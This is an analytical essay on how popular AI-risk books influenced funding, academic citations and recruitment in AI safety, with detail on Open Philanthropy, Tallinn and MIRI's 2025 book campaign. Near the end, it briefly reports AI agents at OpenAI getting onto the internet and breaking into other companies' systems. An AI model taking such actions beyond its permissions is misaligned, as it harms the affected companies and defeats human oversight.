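The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced on 29 August 2016 that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 over five years to launch it at Berkeley under Russell. It was the funder's largest grant in the field up to then, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* gives two main reasons for the grant, neither of which involves a popular book about AI risk. The first is that an academic centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and would help establish the subject as part of mainstream AI. The second is that Russell was the right person to lead it, because Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior academic who was more focused on the risks, and he had co-written one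 of the most widely used AI textbooks.

The grant probably made a large difference. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $340,000 from FLI, but he had already committed most of it or soon would, and $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre of this kind without substantial new money, and knew of no other donor likely to provide that money soon. It gave only a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of Open Philanthropy's advisers.

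The centre is one of the clearest examples of a popular book contributing to alignment research. *Superintelligence* helped persuade Karnofsky, his organisation funded the centre, and the centre trained researchers. Bostrom deserves much less credit than this sequence might suggest, because Karnofsky also had other reasons and Russell was already worried about AI risk.

Russell had not yet published *Human Compatible* when the centre received its first grant, so if either helped the other at that stage, the grant helped the book. After the first five years, Open Philanthropy gave the centre another $11,955,246, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* describes as a renewal to expand its research and student training. The book may have improved Russell's standing by then, but a funder satisfied with the centre would have had ample reason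 to renew without it.

### Tallinn and Yudkowsky's essays

Tallinn's interest began with Yudkowsky's free writing. He came across Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* in 2007, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. In the essay, Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end within thirty years, when machines far more intelligent than people arrived. Tallinn told the interviewer Nathan Labenz in *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* that Good's idea of a machine that keeps improving itself had persuaded him. He had read about it in Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias*.

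Tallinn's 2018 recollection matches what he said in 2011, before any of the seven trade books had come out. In a conversation with Karnofsky that the two edited jointly, he credited the Singularity Institute with bringing the problem to his attention. He put the chance of dying in an AI disaster in double digits and compared his attitude to that of someone seeking a cure for a terminal disease. He was already quoting Bostrom and hoped to meet him the following week.

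Tallinn then used his reputation to make the argument respectable, much as Bostrom's Oxford post did for *Superintelligence*. He told Labenz that the philosopher Huw Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but took them seriously only when someone with a practical background in software did. Tallinn and Price later co-founded CSER with the astronomer Martin Rees. Price and Karnofsky both needed to see a credible person take the argument seriously. A prominent book can prompt such people to speak up, but Price heard the argument from Tallinn in person.

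For about a decade, Tallinn gave small sums to new organisations and gave more if their work went well. In 2017 he decided to give much more. He explained, half-jokingly, that money might become meaningless once human-level AI arrived, so there was no point in having the most of it then. In 2019 he began funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where part-time evaluators recommend grants.

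From 2020 to 2024, the amount Tallinn gave depended partly on the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge* committed him to giving at least the value of 20,000 units of ether each year, at that year's lowest price. For 2021 the minimum was $14.4 million (20,000 × $718.11), and he gave $22 million, according to *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2022). For 2024 the minimum was $42 million (20,000 × $2,100), and his grants reached $51 million. The minimum nearly tripled in those three years because ether became more expensive.

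### What the funding figures measure

The table lists the best-known spending figures alongside the seven trade books. The figures up to 2017 come from AI Impacts. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the field's donors that the grantmaking platform Manifund keeps up to date.

| Year | Amount | What the figure covers | Trade books published |
|---|---|---|---|
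| 2013 | No comparable figure | | *Our Final Invention* |
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Spending across the field | *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Spending across the field | |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Spending across the field | |
| 2017 | $10.5 million | A forecast of spending across the field | *Life 3.0* |
| 2019 | No comparable figure | | *Human Compatible* |
| 2020 | No comparable figure | | *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* |
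| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety grants by Open Philanthropy alone | |
| 2025 | About $409 million | Coefficient Giving's grants from its AI fund and from a fund for catastrophic risks in general | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| 2026 | About $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's planned total for all catastrophic risks | |

Only the first four amounts form a series. They suggest that spending roughly doubled in each of the two years after *Superintelligence*, although the counting method affects the timing. AI Impacts counted money when researchers spent it, not when donors announced it. For the FLI grants, it assumed recipients spent nothing in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, so Musk's January 2015 gift first affects the total in 2016.

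Some of the growth in spending in 2016 may not have paid for more research. AI Impacts guessed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, much more than one at a nonprofit. Several researchers moved from MIRI, FLI and FHI to DeepMind and OpenAI, and these moves raised total spending even though the same people were doing the work.

The later amounts are grant totals, so one year's figure can include all of a five-year award. They exclude other donors and AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. The $46 million and $409 million figures cover different things, so the ninefold difference between them does not reliably measure how much Coefficient Giving's support for AI safety grew in two years. Of the $409 million, $324.3 million came from the AI fund and $85 million from the more general one. The public database also omits some grants. Coefficient Giving later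 said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and recruitment alone, which is more than the database lists for the whole AI fund.

The $1 billion for 2026 is even less comparable, because it is a plan and also covers other dangers, such as engineered diseases. By mid-October the database listed about $287 million from the same two funds for 2026, though it omitted at least one grant of $160 million.

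None of these totals covers only alignment research, but Coefficient Giving's funding had clearly grown enormously. Its grant of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, is forty times what MIRI and FHI together spent in 2014.

SFF's records are easier to compare because they cover one organisation. It distributed $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Nearly all of the last increase came from one additional donor rather than a sudden rise in enthusiasm. Moskovitz, who had already paid for Open Philanthropy's work on AI for about ten years, joined the main 2026 round as a second funder with $29.03 million. Tallinn provided $34.10 million, about as much as the whole fund had recommended the year before.

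### The increase in 2025 and 2026

Other donors were also expanding. Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and at one point aimed for $200 million in 2026. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, planned to give up to $100 million across all its causes, compared with about $30 million for AI safety in 2025. Many of these figures are targets or Manifund's estimates, and some money is counted twice because donors give through one another. Still, because so many funders grew at the same time, one donor's reading probably doesn't explain the growth.

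Funders have said more about what they support than about why they are giving more. Their stated reasons mostly concern AI itself. In 2024 Open Philanthropy said that interest in its work had risen sharply as AI progress accelerated. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years. His sister Lisa, who runs their foundation, said at the time that the field needed more people and "more independent capital to support them". As early as 2018, Tallinn said he was hurrying because he feared money would lose its meaning.

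The AI boom also made some donors much richer. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic (Hsu, *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*). This wealth does not automatically go back into AI safety. When Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures (Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation) invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. They want to fund AI policy work without a financial interest in the companies it would affect. Astralis, a European fund, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

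The OpenAI Foundation is the most direct example of the effect of AI wealth, because this nonprofit's ability to give depends on the value of its large stake in OpenAI. Manifund lists no AI safety funding from the foundation in 2025 but expects $250 million in 2026, which would make it the second-largest funder in the digest. The estimate is based on the foundation's announcements in June, when it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience" and planned to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year.

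How much of this will reach alignment is uncertain. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, but also protection against biological and cyber attacks and AI's effects on young people. By 1 November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of the grants it had been finalising. Its large stake in a very valuable company explains its arrival as a funder more simply than any book does.

Some of the increase in funding came before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published in September 2025, so the book cannot have caused it. Longview's Frontier AI Fund had been making grants since December 2024, and Schmidt Sciences selected 27 projects for a $10 million AI safety programme in February 2025. In April, Tallinn (2025) reported in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that he had already made more than $4 million in grants that year and pledged at least $10 million to SFF's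 2025 round. Manifund's total of $409 million for Coefficient Giving covers a year that was more than two thirds over when the book came out, but it does not show how much the funder had committed by then.

The book could have influenced the money committed in 2026. SFF announced its main recommendations on 30 September, a year after publication, totalling $63.13 million against an original estimate of $14–28 million. The book may have made donors more willing to fund work on restricting AI, which is among Tallinn's priorities. But AI had also advanced during that year and some donors had become richer, so the timing alone cannot show what persuaded them. A direct response is more likely to appear in donations to MIRI, the authors' own institute.

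Yudkowsky and Soares now have some influence over grants. They are among fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, a funding scheme that opened in July 2026 and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Its funders include Moskovitz and Tallinn. Tallinn has taken Yudkowsky's arguments seriously since 2007, so he would probably have wanted Yudkowsky's advice even without the bestseller.

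## Who cites the books

Karnofsky held back from funding alignment for years because he assumed that experts had good reasons to ignore the argument for AI risk. Citations give some idea of how far scholars later took up that argument and which texts they got it from. In research on existential risk, *Superintelligence* has more citations than the field's founding works. Technical papers on alignment seem to rely less on trade books, partly because Bostrom, Russell and their colleagues had already put the main ideas into academic papers.

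### How many citations the books have

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, offer the best comparison. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They picked out the most prominent works: Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced "existential risk", a 2008 book he co-edited, which introduced "global catastrophic risk", and Ord's *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence* had more citations than any of them, although the 2002 paper was published 12 years earlier.

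Absolute citation counts are much less certain. Bostrom's CV gives a total of more than 31,000 academic citations for all his work, while Rankless' *Nick Bostrom*, a 2025 profile based on OpenAlex, gives about 3,100. Much of the gap probably arises because Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper is in the index and has itself been cited.

A citation count for a single book can be even less reliable. Paperguide lists 308 citations for Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, but its record gives the wrong year and uses the text of a review as the abstract, so it may have merged the book with the review.

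An author's career citation total does not help much either. Rankless' *Stuart Russell* gives Russell about 15,200 citations, but the topics it lists are technical, such as planning, logic and Bayesian modelling, and most of his work has nothing to do with *Human Compatible*. Tegmark is a physicist, so his total would be an equally poor guide to *Life 3.0*.

Automatic sorting by discipline can also be badly inaccurate. Rankless files 22 of Bostrom's 47 papers under astronomy and astrophysics and 15 under cognitive neuroscience, though he spent 16 years as a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty. To find out whether philosophers, lawyers or machine-learning researchers cite *Superintelligence* most, someone would have to check the citing papers by hand.

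### What authors cite them for

The sentence around a citation often shows why the author cited the work. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation research, describes Åström's study of how scholars who cited the literary theorist Gérard Genette's books used his term "paratext" in different contexts. A similar study of *Superintelligence* could separate authors who build on Bostrom's argument from those who only mention it.

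*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether what people write about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on that writing. Its tests put a model in a high-stakes situation and offer two actions, one of which is misaligned but would be useful for many different goals. The researchers credit the idea that some actions are useful for many goals to Bostrom's 2012 paper, not to *Superintelligence*, the bestseller that made it famous.

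They wanted test questions based on real AI safety documents, so they gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, 111 posts and essays from two blogs and the writer Joe Carlsmith, 24 podcast transcripts, and the whole of *AI 2027*. A second set of questions came from a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. They used none of the seven trade books. Copyright and length may have been reasons to leave the books out, but the free texts evidently covered the subject well enough.

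In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch and Krueger, the latter of whom entered AI after watching Hinton's course, set out research directions for people who already worried about extinction. Critch and Krueger cite a 2013 paper by Bostrom when noting that existential safety is a hard objective for any one researcher because it involves many present and future stakeholders. Six years after *Superintelligence* was published, they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length, and much of the thinking on the subject was still informal or non-technical.

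By contrast, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) cites Russell and Bostrom as "high-profile endorsements" of AI safety, relying on their reputations rather than their technical ideas.

| Citing work | What it cites | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | Bostrom's 2012 paper | The idea that some actions help with many goals |
| Critch and Krueger | Bostrom's 2013 paper | The difficulty of existential safety as a research objective |
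| *AI Development for the Public Interest* | Russell and Bostrom | Evidence that prominent people support the field |
| Jehn and colleagues | *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* | How ideas about existential risk reached a wider public |

These examples come from different kinds of research and are too few to establish a rule. But they are consistent with technical authors citing whoever first published an idea, while people writing about the field as a whole cite its best-known representatives.

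### Russell's idea before *Human Compatible*

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) is a good test because its main technical proposal has a clear history. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues published a paper on "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" in 2016, a year after FLI's grant to Russell and three years before the book.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's preferences from their behavior. The 2016 paper turns this into a game between a person and a machine. Both score points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn its goal while it acts.

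Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. It expects a tea-lover to choose tea 90% of the time and a coffee-lover to choose tea 20% of the time. When the owner chooses tea, the robot raises its estimate of the probability that she prefers tea to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 82%. Because it is still unsure, it has a reason to ask before throwing away the coffee. She also has a reason to make her choices informative, because she benefits when the robot guesses correctly.

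The same doubt is meant to make the machine safer. A robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop its owner from switching it off, but one that is uncertain can treat her attempt as evidence that it has misunderstood something, and let her. This is Russell's answer to the danger of giving machines rigid goals. Researchers could read the mathematics behind it three years before his book explained the approach to the public.

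Technical researchers still discuss the paper. *AI Alignment* (2023), a large survey of the field, gives cooperative inverse reinforcement learning its own section in the chapter on learning from feedback. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, describe the 2016 paper as influential in presenting alignment as a cooperative process of maximising reward.

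Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values. They started from four technical papers with more than 1,000 citations each, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Two people read each paper. They judged that 82% of the papers treated people's preferences as a substitute for their values, and that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, or choosing whatever scores highest on a numerical measure of how good the results are.

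Most of the credit for these percentages belongs to work other than Russell's proposal, though they might suggest that researchers had adopted it. Developers usually train chatbots by having people compare pairs of responses, fitting a reward function to their choices, and adjusting the model until it scores well. Unlike Russell's robot, the model need not stay uncertain about what people want. One of the four starting papers, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, described learning from human comparisons in 2017, two years before *Human Compatible*. Because Smart and colleagues looked only at papers that cited these four, they may have missed researchers who followed Russell more closely.

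Smart and colleagues cite *Human Compatible* itself for its outlook, grouping it with papers that express the belief that aligning AI with human values could prevent a catastrophe. They cite it again as an example of the field's attachment to economic models of rational choice, which they think describe real people badly. Their review adds to the book's citation count even though they reject one of the book's assumptions.

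For technical researchers, *Human Compatible* mostly summarised work already under way. Its wider effect would have to come from readers who would never have opened the 2016 paper, or from people such as Bengio, who knew the technical field well but learned from Russell why losing control of AI was a serious possibility.

Christian intended *The Alignment Problem* as a summary. His page for the book describes it as a mixture of history and "on-the ground reporting", in which readers meet the researchers already trying to solve the problem. It could bring newcomers to those researchers, but their research programme did not come from the book.

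### How academics reviewed *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* also drew on earlier papers, but reviewers considered it more than a summary of them. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, called it "by far the best work on these issues to date". He wrote that the subject had mostly been confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books such as Barrat's. He found Bostrom's book clearer, more up to date, more rigorous and more comprehensive than these. It persuaded him that scholars could no longer assume they could safely ignore the risks of AI.

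Brundage did not accept all of Bostrom's argument. Bostrom had argued that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once the machine does its own AI research, that effort could rise steeply, and so could its intelligence. Brundage cited an objection from the researcher Katja Grace, who had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that intelligence was a single thing that one project could improve. He saw it as many separate skills, which would make it hard for one project to outpace the rest of the world.

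Bengio had a different doubt, years before he became alarmed himself. He thought AI research might stall as problems became exponentially more complex, leaving computers about as clever as people but with faster access to knowledge.

Brundage also thought the book offered little practical advice. For example, Bostrom recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but gave little idea of which technologies these were or how anyone could do it. Brundage considered the book's analysis of how to keep an AI system safe a more significant contribution.

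The review appeared in *Futures*, a journal about the long-term future, so it reached scholars who might never have seen a MIRI report. The journal received it on 4 September 2014, four months before FLI's open letter, but Brundage revised it the following summer. He had some ties to the field, since he thanks Grace and Seth Baum, a prolific author on catastrophic risk, for comments on drafts.

Reviews of the book also appeared in journals from other disciplines. Thorn (2015) reviewed it for *Minds and Machines*, a journal of philosophy and AI, and Wilson (2017) for an information-science journal he edited. Wilson's review mentions the program AlphaGo's victory over a top Go player and the improvement of Google Translate, both of which came after Bostrom wrote the book.

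This gives some support to the view that *Superintelligence* made AI risk respectable. Academic journals could review a university press book by an Oxford professor, and scholars could cite it without embarrassment. The change was slower in computer science. In 2021 *AI Development for the Public Interest* still called AI safety a "nascent research community" with no independent conference, although the big AI conferences regularly held workshops on it. The workshop organisers could have been responding to Bostrom, to the technical papers and grants that had appeared by then, or both.

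### Studies of the field's growth

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which reviews a different set of papers, dates the start of the growth to 2016 and assumes that deep learning was part of the cause. Both dates fit a delayed response to *Superintelligence*, but they also fit a response to FLI's grants, which started in 2015, or to the rapid progress of AI.

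Research on existential risk allows a slightly better test. Jehn and colleagues found that it grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. The mix of topics stayed fairly similar after 2010, whereas AI's share should have risen after 2014 if Bostrom's book had turned these scholars towards AI. The main changes were a decline in work on governance, a jump in work on pandemics in 2020, and the appearance of research on food security in 2015. The book could still have helped the whole field to grow, and the search would have missed alignment papers that use neither of its two phrases.

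Jehn and colleagues grouped documents by the references they shared, giving less weight to popular ones. If 500 documents cite a book, sharing it adds only 1/500 to the link between any two of them, while sharing a paper with four citations adds 1/4. This sensibly stops one famous book from joining all the documents into one group, but it also makes the groups a poor guide to how much Bostrom influenced each one.

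*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyzes co-authorship rather than citations, because its authors consider citations a noisy sign of how researchers receive an idea. They excluded everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors, 22% of the total. This makes the network easier to study, but it would also exclude a computer scientist who read *Superintelligence*, wrote one safety paper and went back to other work.

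*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnographic study in which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They attributed the community's influence to factors including close-knit networks and shared jargon, and noted that members rely heavily on trust and reputation. A newcomer can learn the jargon from a book but has to make contacts some other way.

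Money also matters. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and AI ethics. Participants liked conferences that brought the two groups together but felt that these still favoured safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". Safety groups could keep that advantage even if academics stopped reading Bostrom.

### Influence without citations, and citations without recruits

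A book can change a field through people who never write papers, as *Superintelligence* did through Karnofsky. A doctoral student at the centre his organisation funded could publish ten papers on alignment without having a reason to cite Bostrom, and engineers who join a company's safety team may publish nothing.

Counting everyone who cites a book as someone it brought into the field would overstate its influence. Several of the AI papers that Jehn and colleagues reviewed argue that the danger is overstated and that biotechnology or nuclear weapons deserve more attention. If these papers cite *Superintelligence*, they also raise its citation count.

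Many other authors use the vocabulary only in passing. Jehn and colleagues found 3,437 documents and kept 1,105 for their review. They removed documents that shared too few references with the rest, and groups of documents that used "existential risk" to mean something else, such as the danger an illness poses to a patient. Even some of the remaining documents were about other subjects and mentioned the risk to humanity only briefly.

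## The 2025 campaign for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, too recently for citations to measure its influence well. But its promotion is better documented than that of any earlier book about AI risk. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it as part of a campaign by their institute, MIRI, which has published accounts of its plans, the launch, its later hiring and the donations it received. MIRI wanted the campaign to build support for halting AI development, because by 2025 it no longer expected alignment research to solve the problem in time.

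### From research to public warning

For most of its history, MIRI studied how to build machines far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. It began cutting back this research in late 2020 and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) explained that its own and others' alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now thought a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI.

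MIRI (2024) wrote in its communications strategy that its new objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI had already ranked policy and communications above research and described its communications work as support for its policy goal. It continued only a small amount of alignment research.

The book should be judged by a different standard from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom wanted to break the problem into pieces that researchers could work on. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that none of the current plans for making superintelligence safe will succeed, so a reader who accepts their whole argument has more reason to campaign than to join an alignment team. Any alignment researchers the campaign recruited would be a side effect. A few months before the book came out, MIRI also published an essay by Joe Rogero,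 one of its writers, rejecting the usual arguments for working at a leading AI company.

### How MIRI promoted the book

Soares announced the book in May 2025, four months before its release, in a post titled *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. He described it as about 60,000 words long and written for a broad audience, and called the project MIRI's "big push to get the world onto a different track". Beneath the post, a reader asked why people who thought the danger was imminent would wait until September. A MIRI employee answered that self-publishing would have been quicker but reached far fewer people than a large publisher and a conventional media tour. The publisher, Little, Brown, had already moved quickly, since a more typical schedule would have taken another 3 to 20 months.

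MIRI worked hard to get pre-orders, which count towards the first-week sales that decide a book's place on the bestseller lists. Early pre-orders also affect how many copies the publisher prints and how prominently shops display the book. Soares had heard that 10,000 pre-orders would give the book a good chance of reaching the list and that 20,000 "would be a big deal". He urged people to order before the first printing in mid-June, and asked anyone with famous friends to help him get endorsements by 30 May, in time to print them on the book.

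Sympathetic writers passed on the request to preorder the book. Aaronson relayed it to readers of his computer science blog in a post also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the same request to effective altruists and called the book a better description of the problem than *Life 3.0*, *The Alignment Problem* or *Human Compatible*. MIRI also held a competition to design advertisements and offered buyers two online events, one of them with Tim Urban of *Wait But Why*.

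The book's endorsers were unusually varied and included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Others, such as Urban, Bengio and Tallinn, had been publicly worried about AI for years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, wrote that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction", but he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His endorsement doesn't show that the book changed his mind about extinction.

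The book went on sale in the United States on 16 September and in Britain two days later. In *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!*, MIRI reminded supporters how much first-week sales mattered and suggested buying copies as Christmas presents. It also asked for reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, published discussion questions, and offered reading groups help and possibly free copies. Yudkowsky and Soares gave interviews to broadcasters including CNN, ABC, NPR and CBS, according to MIRI, and appeared on the podcasts of Ezra Klein and Sam Harris. MIRI puts their total audience in the millions, which is probably far more people than have read the book.

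Promotion continued well after the launch. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that the book was available in seven other languages by June 2026, with German and Mandarin editions due later that year. 80,000 Hours and the animation channel Rational Animations both made free videos based on it. On the first anniversary, the authors gave away 1,000 electronic copies.

### How many people bought it

Neither MIRI nor Little, Brown appears to have published a sales total. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, but a ranking depends on what else is selling that week and cannot be converted into a number of copies. Soares mentioned 10,000 pre-orders only as a target for getting onto the list. Without a sales figure, the book's readership cannot be compared with that of *Superintelligence*, which took more than six years to sell 250,000 copies.

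The first-week ranking is also an unreliable sign of interest among new readers, because it combines their purchases with those of existing supporters. MIRI (2026) told its supporters that "without all of your help, we might never have gotten on" the list. Many of them already agreed with Yudkowsky, and some were buying copies to help the campaign. Their purchases could still have brought in new readers, since shops promote bestsellers and journalists write about them, which was the reason for organising the pre-orders.

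### The donations that followed

MIRI did not expect to make money from the book. MIRI (2025) said in its fundraising appeal that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it had earned. Any financial benefit would therefore have to come from donors, and in December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It hoped to raise $6 million, which would have increased its reserves from $10 million to $16 million, enough to cover about two years of its projected budget.

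| When | Amount | Source | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $15.6 million, spread over several years | A long-time supporter | No book was involved |
| December 2025 | $1.8 million | About 350 donors | None for the group |
| December 2025 | $1.6 million | The Survival and Flourishing Fund | To match other donations |
| January 2026 | $2.9 million | An anonymous donor | To complete the fundraiser's goal |
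| Early 2026 | $10 million | Dustin Moskovitz | None |

The 350 donors are the most likely to include people the book persuaded. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), 195 of them were new and gave 38% of the money, or about $685,000. The new donors gave an average of about $3,500 each, compared with $7,200 for the 155 returning donors. Even if every new donor gave because of the book, their donations would cover less than a tenth of the $7.1 million MIRI expected to spend in 2025.

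Many of MIRI's donors probably had reasons other than the book. MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019, so its new donors could include anyone who had become worried about AI since then, for example after ChatGPT. The matching grant doubled the value of the first $1.6 million and expired on 31 December. MIRI received 71% of the donations on or after Christmas Day, and almost a third on the last day of the year. This timing looks more like a response to the deadline than to a book published three months earlier. On the other hand, MIRI might have raised more if cryptocurrency prices had not fallen in late 2025, since it says that donors who hold cryptocurrency have historically given it much more during booms.

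The book had little to do with the matching grant, since Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, was convinced of the danger long before the book came out. The fund had also offered the money before anyone could tell from the fundraiser whether the book had won MIRI new supporters.

In January, MIRI had counted just over $1.6 million in donations. With the match, it was still about $2.8 million short of its target. An anonymous donor got in touch to make up the difference and gave $2.9 million. MIRI does not say why the donor wanted to help it reach the target.

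Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI is harder to explain. He had long funded AI safety, had discussed it in 2025 in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, and gave to other funds in the field in 2026. Coacci (2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, reports that he and Cari Tuna had given away more than $600 million in 2025. The MIRI gift was less than 2% of that, so he need not have changed his mind to make it.

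The book could have influenced both large donors by showing that MIRI could run a public campaign. When MIRI published its 2024 update, a commenter objected that it contained "barely any details" of the institute's work that year and asked why anyone should fund it over other organisations. An employee replied that MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing, and that donors could reasonably wait for a proper appeal. A year later, MIRI could point to a bestseller and a long list of interviews. This could plausibly explain why large gifts arrived in early 2026, but neither donor is on record as citing it as a reason.

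The 2021 donation shows that MIRI could attract this much money without a trade book. That year, MIRI announced that a long-time supporter would give $2.5 million a year for four years and about $5.6 million more in 2025. The total was nearly as large as the December fundraiser and the two 2026 gifts combined ($16.3 million). But the 2021 donor was funding an institute that still did mainly technical research. MIRI had been unsure whether anyone would fund its new strategy on the same scale, and the recent gifts showed that donors would.

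Very little of this money is likely to reach alignment research. MIRI projected that in 2026 it would spend $3.2 million on public outreach, $2.6 million on running the organisation and $2.3 million on research, and most of the research was on governance. So if the book raised money, it was mainly for the campaign to stop AI development.

### Whether readers joined the field

MIRI grew after the book came out, but most of the new posts were in communications. In a December hiring notice, published "in the wake of the success" of the book, MIRI (2025) sought two to eight people for jobs such as managing social media, writing and building relationships with journalists. By March 2026 the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13.

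The book helped MIRI justify this expansion, and the new donations made it easier to afford. However, expanding the team was already a major focus for MIRI in 2024, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. MIRI has not said how many people applied or how many of them had read the book. At least one new employee, Alana Horowitz Friedman, soon began co-writing MIRI's newsletter, but she does not say there what led her to apply.

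In late 2025 the governance team also hired Brian Abeyta, a former Pakistan director at the White House National Security Council, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist who had contributed to research at Epoch. MIRI's *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* advertised eight-week fellowships for early 2026 at $1,200 a week. MIRI does not attribute any of this interest to the book, and the fellows were to work on governance, not alignment.

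Other organisations did more to turn readers into researchers. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the companion page to its video about the book, links to training and jobs in the field, as well as several critiques. Center for AI Safety's *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters* invites the book's readers to subscribe to a newsletter and recommends the center's own textbook. A reader could follow one of these links and be doing alignment research a year later, even though Yudkowsky and Soares think such research will not succeed in time. The two organisations probably know how many people clicked, but neither has published how many readers went on to change careers.

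The book appears to have affected people who were already interested. One early reader, who had followed the subject for years, wrote beneath Soares's announcement that it had turned a general worry about AI into a firm belief that nobody could make superintelligence safe with current methods. Attendees at Soares's Harvard talk about the book were surveyed on their views before and after, and MIRI presented the survey as evidence that the talk had "made waves". Even a large change of opinion would not show whether anyone later acted on it.

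At the end of 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, though it believed that strangers, friends and policymakers had become more receptive. It also noted that news coverage of AI now routinely mentioned the possibility of a rogue superintelligence.

Later events make it harder to estimate how much of that attention was due to the book. The documentary *The AI Doc*, which includes an interview with Yudkowsky but was not a MIRI production, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days in March 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet that summer and broke into other companies' systems. In autumn 2026, MIRI declared that a global conversation about AI had begun. It cited incidents like these, a resignation from Anthropic, and calls from AI company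 chiefs and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, but did not list the book among the causes.

The same problem affects the translations. Linß (2026) reviewed the book for a German news service that September, in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, and observed that its subject was booming because experts and company heads were issuing warnings and reports of misbehaving AI agents were increasing. A German reader who bought the book then may already have been worried and wanted an explanation.

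### What reviewers thought

Newspaper critics disagreed sharply about the book. According to Wikipedia, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in The New York Times. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian called it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and thought anyone who cared about the future had a responsibility to read it.

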